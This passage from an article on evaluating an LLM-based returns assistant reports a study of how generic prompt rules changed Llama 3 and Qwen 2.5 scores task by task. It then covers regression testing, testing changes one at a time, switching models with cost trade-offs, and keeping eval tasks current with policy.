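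A later version of the paper gave stronger evidence. It tested Llama 3 and another small model, Qwen 2.5, on 30 cases of each task. The extraction cases required a strict data format, the document cases required citations and expected terms from the source, and the instruction cases covered requirements such as word counts and refusals. Besides a simple baseline prompt, it tried generic rules added to the user's message, a fuller set of standing instructions, and added guidance designed not to conflict with the task.

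| Task and model | Baseline | Generic rules | Fuller instructions | Non-conflicting guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, Llama 3 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Extraction, Qwen 2.5 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Documents, Llama 3 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Documents, Qwen 2.5 | 26 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Instructions, Llama 3 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

With generic rules, Qwen's total across the three tasks fell only from 50 to 48 out of 90. A team that looked only at the total would have missed a gain of 18 cases on extraction and a loss of 17 on documents. With the fuller instructions, the total rose to 65, but document answers still got worse. A fifth version, which added only a short reminder to follow instructions, changed almost nothing.

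Llama's extraction results also reversed between the two versions of the paper. The simple prompt passed every case in the first comparison but none in the second, where any text around the data counted as a failure. A stricter grader may explain much of the difference, and the reversal shows how much a verdict on a prompt can depend on the test.

The experiment also used small models, and larger ones may react differently. It ran each case once, and the same person wrote the prompts, tasks and checks. The document check looked for citation marks and expected words but did not test whether the source supported each claim. Still, the fall from 26 to 9 is too large to dismiss as chance, and it is a good reason to report each task's score separately.

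A team should also test changes separately. If the shop rewrites the prompt and replaces the retrieval step on the same day, a four-point gain could be an eight-point gain from one and a four-point loss from the other. By testing them one at a time, the team can keep the change that helped and drop the other.

This method can miss changes that work only together. An instruction to cite the relevant paragraph of the returns policy is useless until retrieval supplies paragraph numbers. When the team suspects that two changes depend on each other, it can run four versions: the old system, each change alone, and both together. It can also test several small wording edits as a group if the eval is too small to detect the effect of each one.

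After each change, the team should rerun the regression evals, including those for tasks it didn't mean to affect. One failure doesn't always mean the change broke something. If a suite has 100 tasks and the assistant passes each 99% of the time, each run has a 63% chance of at least one failure. The team can repeat the failed task several times with the old and new versions before rejecting the change. A privacy leak should stop the release even if it happens only once.

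### Adopting a new model

A new model can change every part of the assistant's behaviour, so the team should run the whole suite on it. The new model may score unfairly low at first because the prompt was written for the shop's current model. In the prompt experiment, the generic rules helped Llama slightly with documents but made Qwen much worse. The team should run the new model once with the old prompt and again after adjusting the prompt for it, then compare the two models on held-out tasks.

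Anthropic points out that a team can also use a fixed set of tasks to track response time, token use, cost per task and error rates. The team can use these figures to choose between models with similar success rates, but it needs to weigh any savings against extra mistakes. Because a correct answer is worth $40 more to the shop than a wrong one, a one-point fall in the success rate costs the shop an average of 40 cents per request. A model that saves ten cents per request but makes one more mistake in every 100 would therefore leave the shop 30 cents worse off per request.

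The shop can apply the same release rules to the new model as to the old one, starting with privacy. If the new model passes and handles more requests correctly, the shop can try it on a small share of traffic. If it does worse on exchanges but better on everything else, the shop could keep the old model for exchanges, though it would then have two systems to test.

Sometimes the provider changes the model. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends using a fixed model version where possible and rerunning the evals after any update, even a minor one.

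### Keeping the suite current

The quality of these decisions depends on the quality of the eval tasks. Anthropic tried several arrangements before settling on one where a dedicated team handles the shared software, and product teams and experts run the evals themselves. It says product teams should maintain evals as routinely as they maintain software tests.

The shop is too small for a dedicated team, but it can name one engineer to maintain the software and the returns manager to maintain the expected answers. The product manager would own the release rules and make sure the other two have time for the work. If nobody is responsible for this upkeep, people may keep running the suite long after its expected answers have stopped being correct.

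Suppose the shop extends its limit for reporting damage from 30 days to 45. The customer who waited three months still gets no refund, but the reply must now cite the 45-day limit. The customer whose neighbour received the kettle 33 days ago is now clearly entitled to a refund, so the assistant should pay it instead of opening a case for staff. An assistant that follows the new policy would fail both tasks until somebody updates them. If each task is labelled with the policy rule it depends on, the returns manager can find the affected tasks when the rule changes.

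The team should also record who decided each task's expected answer, when and why. Only six of the 19 practitioners in van der Maden and colleagues' study described documenting and sharing their methods. One of them, the researcher who had asked about the score of 0.5, wanted a record of why the team had chosen each measure so that nobody would have to "reinvent the wheel".
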